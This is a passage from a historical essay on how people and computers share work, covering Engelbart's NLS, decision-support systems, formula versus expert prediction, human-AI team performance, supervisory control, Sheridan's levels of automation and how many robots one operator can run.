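The architect acts in every row, several times in some. His longest pause is the few minutes he spends studying the plan. The clerk never proposes a layout, chooses the thickness of a wall or declares the design finished. Engelbart expected many of the clerk's operations to take only a few thousandths of a second. If the architect gives a command every ten seconds and each takes five thousandths of a second to carry out, he uses one two-thousandth of the machine's time. He has to give the building his full attention, but time-sharing can put the rest of the machine's time to use.

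In Engelbart's example of the reflecting window, the architect has to deal with the unforeseen. The clerk computes the glare because the architect thought to check for it, and would not have reminded him if he had forgotten about drivers. Engelbart doesn't say what the architect does next. The architect might move the window, plant a tree or decide that half an hour of glare in midsummer is acceptable, and he has to make that choice himself because the computation doesn't settle it.

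At the end, the architect can store the design and the reasoning behind it on a tape, which a builder, the client or another architect can then explore and annotate. Engelbart presented the scene as fiction to make the idea easier to picture, so it is good evidence of the division of work he wanted, but not evidence that architects would design better buildings this way.

### The oN-Line System

Engelbart's group then built a system of this kind for working with text, the oN-Line System (NLS). The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* dates the invention of the mouse to 1963, an early prototype with a display to 1964 and a working system to 1967. Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco on 9 December 1968, showing the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Scientific American's *The Computer Mouse at 40* (2008) also lists links between files and a way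 of addressing individual objects within them among the features shown.

NLS stored a document as numbered statements arranged in a hierarchy, like a detailed outline. A statement could be a heading, a phrase or a whole paragraph, and the user could refer to it by its number. Each workstation had a television display, a typewriter keyboard, a mouse and a handset with five piano-like keys. The user could type letters on the handset with one hand, as text or commands, while pointing with the mouse in the other.

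Five keys allow 31 chords, and 26 of them stood for the letters of the alphabet. *Design Considerations for Knowledge Workshop Terminals* (1973) explains that the three mouse buttons shifted the chords among four sets of meanings, three for typewriter characters and one for controlling how the screen displayed a document. This gave up to 124 signals. Pressing and releasing one button cancelled a command, but holding it down while playing a chord produced a capital letter. An expert could therefore give many instructions without moving either hand to the keyboard, but a beginner had to learn the code first.

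The people who built the system were the first to learn it. In 1962, Engelbart had recommended that the researchers pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next ones. He proposed starting with a system for computer programmers, so that each improvement would help the team make more. This policy became known as bootstrapping. Electronic Design (1969) described the group using its own tools to remove annoyances and restructure its languages, programs and hardware. In a report on the first year of a 1968 contract, Engelbart, English and Evans tabulated the intervals between the characters that individual users typed.

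Bootstrapping helps most if the tools speed up all of the work. Suppose the first version takes 12 months to build, and each version lets the team build the next one 10 per cent faster. The tenth version takes about five months. But if the tools speed up only half of the work, the tenth takes eight and a half months, and no version can take less than six.

The policy has a clear advantage for a system that needs constant human direction, because a builder who finds a command awkward can change it the next day without persuading anyone else that it matters. But he is also an unusual user, since he chose to join the project, knows how the system works, and uses it all day on a computer reserved for the group. Electronic Design reported that the team offered its own use of the tools as proof that computers could improve the quality of thinking. Their experience shows that skilled and willing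 people could work this way, but someone would have had to compare them with a similar group using ordinary tools to show that they thought better.

### A better-trained person

NLS and the architect's clerk both need a skilled person to direct them continuously in small steps, which can be hard work. One remedy is to let the machine do more between instructions, as Licklider hoped problem-solving programs would and as the OLIVER was supposed to do for everyday business. Engelbart's remedy was to train people to give better instructions faster.

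Engelbart illustrated this in 1962 with an imaginary expert named Joe. He has the reader watch Joe work without understanding what Joe is doing, because Joe uses so many unfamiliar symbols and abbreviations. Joe can send over a thousand different signals with a single stroke of either hand. He has one-stroke abbreviations for the 150 most common words, which make up about half of ordinary text, and he can enter 180 words a minute. The computer does little on its own beyond predicting what Joe is about to type, and Joe steers through its predictions.

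Wiener had worried that a fast machine might do damage before anyone noticed. Joe has little reason to fear this because the computer does so little between his instructions. But he can direct only the work he is attending to, and the work stops when he goes to lunch. Licklider had thought of symbiosis as an interim stage, whereas Engelbart set no end date for the arrangement. He expected people and their tools to keep improving together for as long as the contributing sciences advanced.

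The amount of training required could put most people off. Engelbart recognized that some research projects would have to rule out extensive retraining or "undignified behavior", though he thought others might allow years of special training, or even drugs. He pointed out that driving a car through traffic also takes training, and that people learn to do it in small steps. He also expected demonstrations of the new methods to attract competitive people, who would create a market for more radical equipment.

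His brick experiment partly supports this reply. Typing was 13 seconds faster than writing with a pencil, but only because the typist had already learned to type. Whether a skill is worth learning depends on how much someone uses it. If learning the handset and its commands takes 100 hours and saves an hour a day, the user recovers that time in 100 working days. If it saves five minutes a day, that takes 1,200 working days, or about five years. Engelbart's colleagues were in the first position, and most people who later bought computers were probably closer to the second.

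*Douglas Carl Engelbart*, a historical article, credits Engelbart with the mouse and the window-style screen, and finds many of his ideas in personal computers and the early World Wide Web. But the market mostly favored computers that were easier to learn than his. Ordinary computers did not come with the five-key handset, so their users did not have to learn its chords. The Alto, a research computer that Xerox built in the 1970s, had a display that could turn each dot black or white. The interview book *Designing Interactions* explains that this let designers use the traditions of typography and make the screen look like the page of a book. The Alto's designers also came close to the desktop metaphor still used today. A newcomer could recognize a page or a desktop without learning a code.

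Direct manipulation, in which users point at visible objects and move them, kept Engelbart's continuous human direction but required much less skill. It also brought back some of the limits he had wanted to escape. In 1962 he had urged people to stop thinking of information as marks on a sheet of paper, because a computer could rearrange it to suit their needs at the moment. The success of screens that looked like paper suggests he overestimated how much most people would be willing to learn. He may still have been right about what they could have done with the training, since few of them ever tried it.

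## Decision-support systems and the moving line between routine and judgment

Few business managers would have completed the training Engelbart had in mind. *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process* (Scott Morton and Stephens, 1968) described a display terminal that "an executive with no computer knowledge and a busy schedule" could use comfortably. Michael Scott Morton, who taught at MIT, and James Stephens, who worked for the manufacturer Westinghouse, were already urging computer departments to develop "decision-support systems" as direct aids to managers.

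Engelbart's architect needed his computer clerk all day, but a manager used the terminal only while making a particular decision. Designers of decision-support systems therefore had to distinguish decisions that needed a manager from those a computer could make alone.

### Simon's two kinds of decision

Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, studied how organizations make decisions and helped write some of the first artificial intelligence programs. In 1960 he called a decision programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and someone has worked out a definite way of handling it. He called a decision nonprogrammed if it is new, if its structure is elusive or complex, or if it is so important that it "deserves a custom-tailored treatment". For nonprogrammed decisions, an organization has to rely on its general capacity for intelligent action. Simon regarded the two types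 as opposite ends of a continuum.

Programmed decisions do not require a computer. A clerk who looks up a discount in a rule book makes one, and his work is routinizable in Licklider's sense. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) therefore renamed programmed and nonprogrammed decisions "structured" and "unstructured", to describe the problem rather than the machine.

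Simon's definition includes two reasons for leaving a decision to people. The first is that nobody knows a procedure for making it, which no longer applies once somebody finds one. The second is that the decision is too important to leave to a procedure, which may remain true however good the procedure becomes. Most of the later argument about decision support concerned the first reason.

Simon also divided decision-making into phases. Intelligence, in the military sense, means searching for conditions that call for a decision. Design means inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice means selecting one. For example, a warehouse manager notices that stocks of paper are low, works out what he could order and from whom, and picks an order. The phases nest inside one another. While working out the possible orders, the manager may discover a new problem, such as a supplier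 who has raised his prices, which requires its own intelligence, design and choice.

Any phase of a decision can be structured while the others are not. Gorry and Scott Morton described cases in which finding the problem is difficult but designing and choosing a solution is fairly easy. They suggested that the person and the computer should look for the problem together, and that the computer should then do the rest. This gives the computer the final choice, which the person would make under the usual division where humans set goals and machines execute. If all the phases are unstructured, they thought a computer could only provide data and useful ways of displaying it.

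### The forecast for 1980

Simon expected machines to become capable of making even the unstructured decisions, so if people kept making them, it would be for some other reason. He wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In an essay that year on whether machines would manage the corporation, he gave the period as "much less than twenty-five years". He would have been surprised if machines took more than a decade to match the brain's ability to solve problems, though he expected eyes, hands and legs to take longer.

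The deadlines passed in 1980 and 1985 with machines nowhere near able to do every job. About forty years after the second, AI systems do much of the thinking and deciding that Simon meant, but they still cannot do all human work. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, mentions a 1994 interview in which Simon maintained that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by a factor of four. He had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and one first beat the champion in a match forty years later, in 1997. The factor is right for chess, but his claim about his other predictions is hard to accept.

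Many of Simon's colleagues were more cautious. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, reports a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists in or near AI. Of these, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take longer.

Muehlhauser also points out that people usually quote Simon's forecast without the qualification that followed it. Simon expected the work machines actually did to depend on comparative advantage, not just on what they were able to do. If a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer, he argued, a firm will use it for bookkeeping, where each hour of computer time saves ten times as much labor, and will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Executives might keep handling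 employees' grievances while computers made the investment decisions, even if the computers were better at both. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 RAND Corporation paper, similarly predicted that the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economic consequences.

This qualifies Simon's forecast about jobs, but his date for what machines could do was still wrong. The argument also depends on computer time being scarce. Once an hour of machine dictation costs less than an hour of a stenographer's wages, a firm can automate both jobs, and stenographers are now rare. Comparative advantage explains why people would still be relatively best at something, but the pay for that work could still be less than a living wage.

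### The grid of 1971

Gorry and Scott Morton noted that businesses had spent fifteen years buying computers and building "management information systems", but these had hardly affected how managers made decisions. To find out where the effort had gone, they combined Simon's distinction with a classification by Robert Anthony of Harvard. Anthony distinguished three kinds of activity. Strategic planning sets an organization's objectives and the policies for its resources. Management control is how managers make sure that people use those resources effectively. Operational control ensures that specific tasks, such as making a particular part, go well.

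| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Reordering a part the company uses in large numbers | Making production decisions from short-term forecasts | Choosing an oil company's mix of tankers and pipelines |
| Unstructured | Scheduling jobs on the machines in a workshop | Preparing a budget | Deciding whether to buy another company |

Gorry and Scott Morton's grid separates how important a decision is from whether it needs human judgment. A fleet of tankers is very expensive, but they thought the choice of ships depended largely on economics and could probably be settled by a simulation. Workshop scheduling was a frequent task, but it was unstructured because nobody had a good model of it. Organizations had so far used computers almost entirely for structured operational decisions.

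The columns also require different information. Operational control often uses detailed, accurate figures from inside the organization. Strategic planners only occasionally need information, and it can be broad, less accurate summaries, with much of the material coming from outside. Gorry and Scott Morton therefore opposed the fashionable "total systems approach", in which one linked system built on detailed operating records would serve everyone up to the president.

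*An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* (1989) tested this part of the scheme in a laboratory with MBA students and found firm support for the assumption that the characteristics of information differ between types of system in the expected direction. The students' ability to distinguish those characteristics depended partly on how the experimenters presented the material and on the students' field dependence, which is how strongly the surroundings affect someone's perception of a detail. The experiment supports the grid as a description of information, but it did not test whether companies that used the grid built better systems or whether decisions move from one row to the other.

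Gorry and Scott Morton wrote that the line between structured and unstructured decisions "is moving down over time". When people understand a decision better, they can write rules for it and let a system make it. Reordering stock had once been the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a big difference to profits. By 1971, a set of rules could reorder standard items better, on average, than most people.

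Decision support speeds this up. Before building a system for an unstructured decision, an analyst must model how the manager makes it, and Gorry and Scott Morton considered the manager the main source for that model. If some phase turns out to follow a rule, the analyst can automate it, so a manager who explains his methods carefully is helping to hand over part of his job.

Calling a decision "unstructured" may also reflect what the analyst knows more than the decision itself. Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théoret (1976), in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, studied 25 real decisions and found that they shared a basic pattern, which is why the word is in quotation marks in the title. However, this pattern is not yet a procedure for making decisions. An observer may learn from it that managers usually look for ready-made solutions before designing new ones, but a manager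 could not use it to choose which company to buy.

### Ordering 500 cartons

The rules for reordering stock centre on a formula called the economic order quantity, which Gorry and Scott Morton named but did not print. Suppose a warehouse sells 10,000 cartons a year at a steady rate. Placing an order costs $50, whatever its size, and keeping one carton for a year costs $4.

If the warehouse orders Q cartons at a time, it places 10,000/Q orders a year, which cost 50 × 10,000/Q dollars. Its stock falls steadily from Q to zero between deliveries, so it holds Q/2 cartons on average, at a cost of 4 × Q/2 dollars. Larger orders lower the first cost and raise the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

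order quantity = √(2 × yearly demand × cost per order ÷ yearly holding cost per unit)

= √(2 × 10,000 × 50 ÷ 4) = √250,000 = 500

The warehouse places 20 orders a year and spends $1,000 on ordering and $1,000 on storage.

People still supply the figures by forecasting demand and deciding what an order really costs, including whether to count the time of a clerk who would draw his salary anyway. Fairly large errors in these figures add little to the total cost. A manager who believes that an order costs $25 when it really costs $50 will order about 354 cartons at a time, and his true yearly cost will be about $2,121, only 6 per cent above the minimum.

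Leaving something out of the criterion can cost much more than getting a figure wrong. The formula minimizes the cost of ordering and storage but omits the cost of running out of stock. It also gives the size of each order but not when to place it. If the warehouse sells 40 cartons a day and delivery takes five days, it has to reorder when 200 are left, and it will run out whenever a delivery is late or sales are higher than usual. Keeping 100 cartons in reserve costs another $400 a year. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often the manager is willing to leave an order unfilled, which he meant to settle with his target of filling 98 orders in 100.

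The formula also doesn't determine whether to stock the item at all, and it assumes that the supplier can deliver. If the mill burns down, the formula will still give an order size of 500 cartons. Gorry and Scott Morton called the problem fully structured only in a simple case, where deliveries are predictable and demand and costs are known fairly accurately. A person has to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

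Even so, the formula greatly reduces the number of decisions people make. With 5,000 items and 20 orders a year for each, they would otherwise make 100,000 decisions a year. If they review the figures for each item once a year and deal with the 1 per cent of orders that go wrong, they make 6,000. Most of these decisions set figures in advance, and only about four orders each working day need an immediate decision.

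### Whether an infinite supply of problems is enough

Gorry and Scott Morton did not expect managers to lose their jobs as the line moved, because "we are dealing with an infinite set of problems". They wrote that for every problem people solved, ten more were waiting.

Even if this is true, it does not settle how many managers a firm will need. That depends on how many new problems the firm thinks worth a manager's time each year and how long each one occupies him before somebody reduces it to a procedure:

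problems in managers' hands = new problems taken up per year × years each stays unstructured

Suppose a firm takes up 100 new problems a year, each stays unstructured for three years, and a manager can handle ten at once. The firm has 300 open problems and needs 30 managers. If better analysts and computers cut the three years to six months, it has 50 open problems and needs only five managers. To need all 30, it would have to take up 600 new problems a year. There may well be that many, but the firm will pay to solve them only if the solutions are worth more than the managers' salaries.

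The argument also rests on the assumption that every new problem starts below the line. That was reasonable in 1971, when a computer could do almost nothing with a problem until somebody had modelled it. A machine that could begin work on an unfamiliar problem by itself might handle some of the ten waiting problems before a manager saw them.

The history of office work partly supports Gorry and Scott Morton. Langlois quotes Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of information technology at work, which describes how companies took the most easily explained parts of executives' jobs and moved them down the hierarchy, creating middle management and clerical work. The higher positions survived and kept the skills that nobody could spell out, but the new lower jobs were full of the tasks that were easiest to automate next.

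Scott Morton had already seen a sign of this in his own research. He and Stephens noted that managers with a shared terminal seemed to have less need for "some person in the middle" to interpret data and mediate between departments, and they expected that person's duties to change. Even if the managers never ran out of problems, the person who used to prepare their figures might still lose that work.

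### Planning production at Westinghouse

Managers at Westinghouse's Laundry Equipment Division used the terminal to plan sales and production for the coming months. They needed a plan for each model and each of its colours, and the plans also had to add up to a sensible total. A production figure that looked right for one washing machine could be wrong given the total load on the factory.

The computer supplied sales history, past production schedules, stock levels and a first forecast of future sales, mostly as graphs. The marketing manager estimated how his promotions and his competitors would affect that forecast. The production manager knew the condition of the factory and the labour situation. The managers changed the figures with a light pen or keyboard and saw the consequences within about ten seconds. The data were at least a week old, but that didn't matter for decisions of this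 kind as long as the computer responded quickly.

Scott Morton and Stephens described the effects by Simon's phases. The managers browsed the data for problems and found more than before. The graphs made trends and deviations stand out, which gave the managers clearer premises for designing solutions. They also tried several solutions to a problem and compared the results, whereas before they had argued about what the results might be. The system, which Scott Morton and Stephens called "reactive", proposed nothing itself. They wrote that research had begun on an "intelligent" successor that would watch the user and suggest alternatives.

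The best-known result comes from a later paper, Scott Morton's *Program Management and Interactive Management Decision Systems* (1970). It describes three managers who had needed five full days of meetings for their planning. After six months with the terminal, they needed about half a day. Scott Morton does not name the company, but the details suggest that this was the same case.

The managers had the same data as before, so the saving did not come from better information. The display may account for only part of it, because the managers had also had six months of practice with a process that researchers had just analysed closely. Scott Morton reported no comparison with managers who got the analysis without the terminal. Neither paper gives figures, such as stock levels or lost sales, to show whether the plans improved.

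He called his specific findings tentative. He knew of at least two successful installations and several less successful ones, where the users had learned something but had not changed how they made decisions. He thought that in some failures the designers had given managers quick access to information they did not need. He and Stephens had earlier attributed their success at Westinghouse more to luck than to deliberate design.

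The managers didn't have to be as involved as the scientist in Licklider's symbiosis, because they used the system only during planning sessions. During a session they still directed every step, and probably made more decisions an hour than before. They also dealt with unforeseen events, but only those they knew about. The system could not account for a strike or a competitor's sale unless a manager entered its effects.

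### Better choices or less effort

Gorry and Scott Morton suspected that most managers had plenty of information but lacked good ways to use it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment* offers some support. In its experiment, twenty-two graduate business students spent a weekend planning production for a simulated company, and those who received the data as simple summary statistics made better decisions.

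Scott Morton's enthusiasm for graphs needs more qualification. In *A Study of Graphical and Tabular Displays and Their Interaction with Environmental Complexity*, people scheduling production did better with tables in simple conditions and with graphs in moderately complex ones. Westinghouse had many models and colours to balance, so graphs may have suited its managers particularly well.

In *The Use of Information in Decision Making* (1992), Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat found that when people chose among alternatives such as apartments, those with a computer aid did not use more information than those without one. They behaved as if they mainly wanted to keep their effort down. Designers had generally assumed that users would put the effort saved by a decision aid into deeper analysis and so choose better.

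A manager choosing among ten suppliers could score each on eight qualities and add up the weighted scores, but this takes 80 ratings and a good deal of arithmetic. If he instead discards every supplier that is too expensive, then every one that delivers late, he might finish after 16 comparisons. This shorter method can eliminate the best supplier for being a dollar over the price limit. A decision aid that only sorts suppliers by price makes the shorter method even easier, so he will probably keep using it. An aid that fills in the ratings and does the sums can make scoring every supplier the easier method.

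Todd and Benbasat's later experiments, through the 1990s, had similar results. People adopted a more thorough strategy when the aid made it about as easy as the simple one. Decision aids can therefore improve choices, but how much depends on which method the designer has made easy. This gives the designer considerable influence over a decision that officially belongs to the user.

The terminal made each trial almost effortless, so the Westinghouse managers could examine more alternatives than before and still save nine tenths of their time. They are therefore not a counterexample. The laboratory results do not show how managers behave when their own stock is at risk. Students choosing among imaginary apartments may have had little reason to work hard.

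### Predicting by judgment and by formula

Decision-support systems assigned calculation to the machine and judgment to the person. Psychologists had already begun to collect evidence that people were not especially good at judgment, at least when it involved prediction.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. A clinician can read a patient's file and form an opinion, or someone can put the facts into a formula based on earlier cases. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that predicted outcomes such as success in training or committing another crime. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

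In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview information.

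When a formula and an expert perform equally well, the formula is often the better choice because it is cheaper to use and always gives the same answer to the same facts. But even with an average advantage of 10 per cent for formulas, some experts may still be better than the available formula.

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for keeping a person involved. Suppose a formula predicts, from a man's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The mill fire is a similar case. But people tend to see such exceptions too often, and overriding a good formula whenever a case feels special usually makes predictions less accurate.

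Statisticians normally use past cases to calculate the best weight for each fact in a prediction formula. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes (1979) showed that much cruder formulas, including ones that gave every fact the same weight, could still predict outcomes better than experts. In one comparison, judges predicted graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while an equally weighted sum of the same facts had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be perfect.

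Equal weighting works because an expert has already picked out relevant variables, such as test scores and earlier grades, and recognized that higher is better. Dawes thought people were good at this but bad at combining the facts afterwards, because different kinds of information are hard to compare in one's head. He therefore let people choose the variables and used a formula to combine them.

A warehouse manager who followed Dawes would decide that price, punctuality and damage in transit matter when he chooses a supplier. He would then score each supplier on these factors using a common scale, add the scores and accept the result, rather than read the files and pick the supplier he liked. The person chooses the factors, which could pass for preparation, while the machine combines them, which most people would call judgment. This also suggests that the line in the 1971 grid was in the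 wrong place for some decisions. Admitting a student or granting parole feels unstructured to the person deciding, but a simple sum of scores may lead to better decisions.

Researchers in these studies can show that a formula predicted better only if everyone agrees on the outcome and somebody recorded it in enough cases. Grades and repeat offences roughly meet these conditions, but the purchase of a company usually doesn't. A university also can't use a formula that predicts grades to decide whether it should want the students with the highest grades. Meehl and Dawes give strong reasons to use formulas instead of experts for many predictions, but those reasons don't settle what to predict.

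### People and AI deciding together

Decision-support systems were meant to help a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. People working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. There were losses in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising, though only about a tenth of the results came from them.

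In one experiment on recognizing fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues found more generally that the combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. They suggested that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

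Simple arithmetic makes the losses less surprising. Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person then reviews the answers and reverses some of them. Each reversal corrects an error or creates one, so he improves the score only if more than half of the answers he reverses were wrong. If he picked answers at random, about a fifth would be wrong, so he has to do more than two and a half times as well as chance. This gets harder as the machine improves. If the machine gets 95 right, he has to do more than ten times as well as chance.

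Most of those experiments predate the wide use of large language models. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, tested one in a randomized trial with 92 physicians. The physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases, where the right choice often depends on weighing risks and preferences. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, whereas Todd and Benbasat might have predicted that they would simply use the aid to save effort.

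GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it. The estimate allows for a difference of several points in either direction, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. In this trial, using GPT-4 improved the physicians' decisions, but there was no clear sign that they improved on its decisions. The physicians worked from prewritten cases, so they did not have to examine a patient or notice that a file had left something out. Other physicians had chosen what each case should contain and written the scoring guide that defined a good answer.

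## Supervisory control and how many machines one person can direct

The physicians who used GPT-4 made every decision themselves, but engineers who wanted to work on the moon or the sea floor needed machines that could act between instructions.

The remote manipulators of the 1960s were mechanical arms that followed an operator's movements, often through a direct linkage. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, so an operator on Earth controlling an arm there would see the result of each movement about 2.6 seconds after making it. If he kept moving while he waited, he might correct an error that he had already corrected. The safe method is to make a small movement, wait for the picture and make another. A job of 40 movements includes 104 seconds of waiting. On Mars, when the signal takes 20 minutes each way, the same job includes more than a day of waiting.

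William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the remote site that could make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. The operator would send subgoals, such as "pick up the rock", and the remote computer would use its own sensors to work out the movements. If a task's 40 movements can be grouped into four subgoals, the operator's total wait for signals falls to about 10 seconds for the moon and under three hours for Mars.

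Licklider had wanted to give computers goals instead of courses of action. This arrangement, which became known as supervisory control, does so for small, well-defined pieces of work. Sheridan's group at MIT later defined it as one in which the machine controls itself only for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or operates it directly.

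### Taking a nut off a bolt

In the late 1970s T. L. Brooks, a student in that group, was developing SUPERMAN, a system that let an operator teach subgoals to a mechanical arm. To remove a nut, the arm grips it, gives it half a turn and pulls. If the sensors register more than a set force, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm lets go, returns to its starting position and tries again. If they register less, the nut is free. The operator can join this program to another that drops the nut in a box and start both with one button. For the next nut, the operator only has to place the arm's hand on it.

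The operator still decides which nut to remove and how much force counts as resistance, and he can take over at any moment by pulling the control stick. He also has to watch, because the program doesn't limit the number of turns. If the bolt turned along with the nut, the arm would keep turning until he stepped in.

*Supervisory control of remote manipulation* is a preliminary evaluation of a system in which a person and a computer traded control. It reported that operators preferred the system and finished tasks faster with it than with manual control. Supervision can help even without a signal delay, because a computer beside the robot arm can react to a slipping object sooner than a distant operator.

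### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The report is now best known for its list of ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision. The table groups the levels by what the person still decides and uses the condensed wording found in most later writing.

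| Level | What the computer does | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options (2), a few of them (3) or a single suggestion (4) | What to do |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Whether to approve |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Whether to stop it |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then reports every time (7), when asked (8) or when it decides to (9) | Whether to step in afterwards |
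| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The greatest change for the person comes between levels 5 and 6. If a warehouse manager takes a long lunch, orders wait for his approval at level 5, but at level 6 the computer places them while he is away. His silence counts as consent at level 6, so his control depends on whether he is paying attention.

The list covers one decision and leaves out where the goal came from. A machine at level 10 might still be pursuing a goal that its owner gave it. A single number is also a poor description of a system that automates only some parts of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed the second problem by giving each of four functions its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. SAGE, for example, would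 rank high for collecting radar reports and calculating tracks but low for choosing a weapon. Interception would fall in between, since the computer calculated the course and a pilot flew it.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose levels of automation first by their effects on the person's workload, grasp of the situation and skills, and then by how reliable the automation was and how much harm a wrong action could do. This approach is more useful than the Fitts list because it accounts for how automation affects the person's remaining work.

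Sheridan's group did not believe anyone in 1978 knew how to build a fully autonomous undersea robot. They expected that in the long run computers would replace some human functions and demand for other human functions would grow, but they set no date for an end to supervision.

### Counting the machines

A machine's level of automation does not show how much of a person's time the machine takes. An operator who approves every action might do so once a minute or once a month. Roboticists needed to know how much time each robot would take, because they hoped one person could run several.

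Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), started with how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. They called this its neglect tolerance. They compared it with interaction effort, which is roughly the time a person needs to give the robot new instructions. The number of robots that one person can run, or fan-out, is then:

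fan-out = (time unattended + time instructing) ÷ time instructing

If a robot works for 10 minutes after 2 minutes of instruction, fan-out is 12 ÷ 2 = 6. While the first robot works, the person can instruct five others and return just as it runs out of things to do. If each robot can work for 60 minutes after the same instruction, fan-out is 62 ÷ 2 = 31.

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of unattended time to instruction time. Doubling the unattended time from 10 minutes to 20 raises fan-out from 6 to 11, and so does halving the instruction time. But a change that improves one may worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic and can then reason for itself. If it works for an hour but the instructions take 20 minutes to write, one person can run only four such robots. Unattended time can also be a misleading measure of ability. A robot that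 drives at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so an operator can leave it alone for longer, even though it gets less done.

The equation treats instruction time as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expected it to grow with the number of robots. In that time, the person has to choose which robot to attend to, find out what has happened to it (which they called context acquisition), plan its next move and express the plan as commands. They thought context acquisition probably limited fan-out most, however capable the robots were. If looking after 31 robots raised the instruction time from 2 minutes to 5, fan-out would fall from 31 to 13.

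Software can help the operator choose which robot to attend to, though it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich compared the operator to a security guard with many cameras. If the system shows the guard each camera in turn, he may miss a fast intruder. If it shows him the picture with the most movement, he will see a lot of waving trees on a windy night. A program that draws attention to the robot making the least progress may keep sending the operator back to one with a broken wheel, which he would do better to abandon.

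Much of an operator's effort is thinking, which is hard to time. Researchers can instead add robots until the team's performance stops improving, take that number of robots as the fan-out, and work backwards to the instruction time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, similarly calculated interaction effort from measured fan-out and robot activity. Designers can use the results to compare two control panels, but an instruction time calculated from the equation can't also be evidence that the equation is right.

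### Machines that wait their turn

The figure of six robots assumes that they need help one after another at regular intervals, so five work while the person instructs the sixth. Real robots run into obstacles at irregular times, and two may well stop at the same time.

Queueing theory gives a lower figure if the working and instruction times vary randomly around averages of 10 and 2 minutes, following exponential distributions, the usual textbook assumption. Of six robots, only about four are working at any moment, and roughly one is waiting for attention. Each time a robot stops, it waits nearly three minutes on average before the person attends to it. The person is still idle about a fifth of the time, when all six robots are working.

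Mary Cummings and colleagues corrected the equation by adding a robot's waiting time to its instruction time. Waiting time includes the time before the person notices that the robot needs help and the robot's time in the queue.

corrected fan-out = (time unattended + time instructing + time waiting) ÷ (time instructing + time waiting)

The waiting time depends on the number of robots. With four, the average wait in the queue is about 1.3 minutes, which makes the corrected fan-out 13.3 ÷ 3.3, or four. Adding two more robots would raise the average number at work by only one. In practice, arrangements have ranged from two or three people operating a single robot to one person controlling 12 to 16.

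Waiting does little harm if the robot can safely stand still. Olsen and Goodrich described a simple robot that drives in a given direction and stops at a tree or rock. It cannot get into much trouble, and the operator can easily see that it has stopped. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a robot may also keep moving in the wrong direction. Olsen and Goodrich noted that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. Their users often saw this coming and intervened before the robot detected a problem, but a person with 30 other robots to look after is less likely to notice.

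### Bainbridge's ironies

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a similar difficulty in factories, power stations and cockpits. It reported that automation over the previous 15 years had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such jobs are so hard to do well. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuously, such as chemical works.

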